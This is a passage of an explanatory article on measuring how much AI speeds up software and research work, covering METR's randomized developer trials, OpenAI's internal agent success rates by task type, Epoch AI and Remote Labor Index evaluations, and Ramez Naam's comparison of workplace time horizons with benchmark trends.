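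Becker and colleagues list this familiarity as one of five likely causes, along with the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and the developers' excessive optimism about when to use it. The trial was too small to test each cause separately. The researchers also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may already have helped a great deal at the time of the trial.

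The average effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Their results could then range from 55% less time to 193% more, and the chance that AI slows developers down on average would be between 66% and 79%.

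### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
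| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

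Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, so AI seems to make no difference.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks on which AI was prohibited. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on something else, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

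Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR itself doubts that the true gain is that large, and the developers in its first trial gave estimates that were far off.

METR also distinguishes between the gain on tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. These can differ widely because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. Suppose the hire shop's programmer uses an agent to build a chart of drill rentals in two hours instead of 20, a tenfold gain on that task. If the chart was worth only three hours of the programmer's time, nobody would have spent 20 hours on it, so the gain in value is much less than tenfold.

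### Eight hours of progress in 4.4

Studies can prevent developers from choosing their tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

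People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both figures count only active human work, so part of the gain may come from Fable 5 getting more done unattended. All participants could use AI, so none had a reason to drop out to avoid working without it.

The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps overall, only how much more one model helps than another. It also used a single task, on which progress is easy to measure by timing a script. The same change of model might help much less with work that is harder to check.

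Still, the pilot found a difference that could easily fail to show up in merge rates. The Claude Code users in Hua's study were already merging nearly all their pull requests, so their merge rate could rise only slightly, but the time needed to reach a given result can keep falling.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human help:

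| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rose quickly in both groups, and faster in relative terms on the longer tasks. But it varied greatly with the kind of work. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two figures to those in OpenAI's summary:

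| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Monitoring a training run, which can last a long time, means watching its progress and noticing when something goes wrong. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The gap between the top and bottom rows is wider than the gap between March and October on either length of task. For someone at OpenAI deciding what to hand over to AI, the kind of work may therefore matter more than seven months of progress.

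Broader categories show a similar pattern. For August to October, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Programming work in these lists mostly has lower success rates than reading, watching and explaining. However, the breakdowns don't compare tasks of equal length, and a short answer to a technical question may be much less work than a change to a serving system.

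Other signs at the company fit the high score for technical questions. An OpenAI channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help has become less active, and the company knows of no other staffed channel that has taken over the questions. Attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. But some said that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to check closely before building on it. Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some who worked on the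 early training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Estimating success and task length

Unlike benchmark tasks, most work at a company has no tests to decide whether an agent succeeded, and nobody times a person doing the same job for comparison. OpenAI had to estimate both success and task length from records of how its staff used agents.

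OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), outlines the method the company used at the time. An AI agent classified past sessions by whether the task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any point on its graphs that rested on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November report, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

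Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents succeed at 46 tasks, fail at 54, and leave 50 more with no clear outcome. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all the unclear cases were failures, to 64%, if all were successes. Unclear outcomes are probably more common for work that is hard to check, so the reported figures may mostly reflect the work that suits agents best.

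The estimates of human time are another weak point. If the classifier estimates three hours for a task that would take a person one hour, the task is grouped with longer ones, which makes agents look better at long tasks than they are. A consistent error would affect March and October alike, so it would distort measured performance in each month more than the change between them.

According to the September report, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In the same report, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the company's definition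 allows human guidance and the 35% counts only work done without it.

### Work that an employer or client would accept

An agent can complete a task but do it less well than a colleague would. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability.

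This is only indirect evidence about programming, because Epoch AI mainly does research on AI rather than producing software. But it shows that the models with the best benchmark scores in late 2026 didn't always produce work that one fairly technical employer would accept from its staff.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Some projects involve programming, such as game development and data analysis, while others involve product design or scientific writing. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 0.8%. At the time, leading models were already solving more than 70% of SWE-bench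 Verified.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores pool all project types, so they can't show whether agents do better on the software than on the design work. A game can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its code, such as ugly graphics or dull levels, though a freelance developer has to get the graphics and levels right too.

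### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

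Naam compares these horizons with those expected from METR's tasks. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending this trend to the newest models gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its horizon here, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies.

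OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Take three hours (more exactly, 170 minutes) as a typical length for the shorter group of tasks and 340 minutes for the longer one, and assume that success falls with length along METR's type of curve. In October, the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in the shorter group and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, in the longer one. Doubling the length therefore cut the odds by a factor of 1.58, which gives the steepness of the curve:

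$$b=\frac{\ln 1.58}{\ln 2}\approx 0.66$$

The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve, with $b$ close to 1. The horizons that follow are:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The published figures support Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is only minutes long and has grown slowly. At 50% success, however, the horizon is more than two hours and has grown rapidly, doubling about every five months. This is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reports for its own tasks.

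The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it lies far outside their range. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would rise to 24 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would barely change.

A high success rate is especially hard to reach when the work is mixed. If 15% of requests are impossible to complete as written, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for such requests, but it can't remove the large differences between kinds of work. An agent that monitors training runs well but writes serving code badly will have a short 80% horizon on the two combined, however long its horizon is on monitoring alone.

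### Which tasks, and whose hours

The trend at OpenAI also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. Suppose that between March and October the agents' success rate rises from 40% to 70% on routine three-hour tasks and from 10% to 35% on unusual ones. If the share of routine tasks falls from 80% to 50%, because staff have learned to trust the agents with more, the overall success rate rises from 34% to about 53%. With the March mix of tasks it would have risen to 63%, so the company's figures would understate the agents' progress.

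The mix of tasks could also shift the other way, if staff learn which tasks agents fail at and stop assigning them. OpenAI warns that part of the measured improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, and its September report shows shifts in both directions. Researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower the success rate. They were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger, so the growth of its horizon is much less certain than the growth METR measured on a fixed set of tasks.

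The two kinds of horizon may be based on the working speeds of different people. METR measures its horizons in the hours that newcomers to the code would need, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe their own experienced staff, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. At 50% success, METR's estimate of about a working week is roughly 18 times the two hours or so calculated above, and the same adjustment would shrink that gap to less than two times.

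However, ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated the time a newcomer would take, this explanation would no longer hold. Some real gap is likely either way, because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Lee points out that workplace goals can also change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

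Naam's figures are probably the better guide for a manager deciding whether to let an agent do a job unsupervised, because they are based on real requests and count hours as a company would. But they are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work overall. If an agent stops to ask whether deposits count as income, it has failed to finish the hire shop's monthly report without help, yet the owner can answer in a few seconds and still save most of a day.

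Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this difference can be large. METR, in an assessment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. Anthropic's staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.
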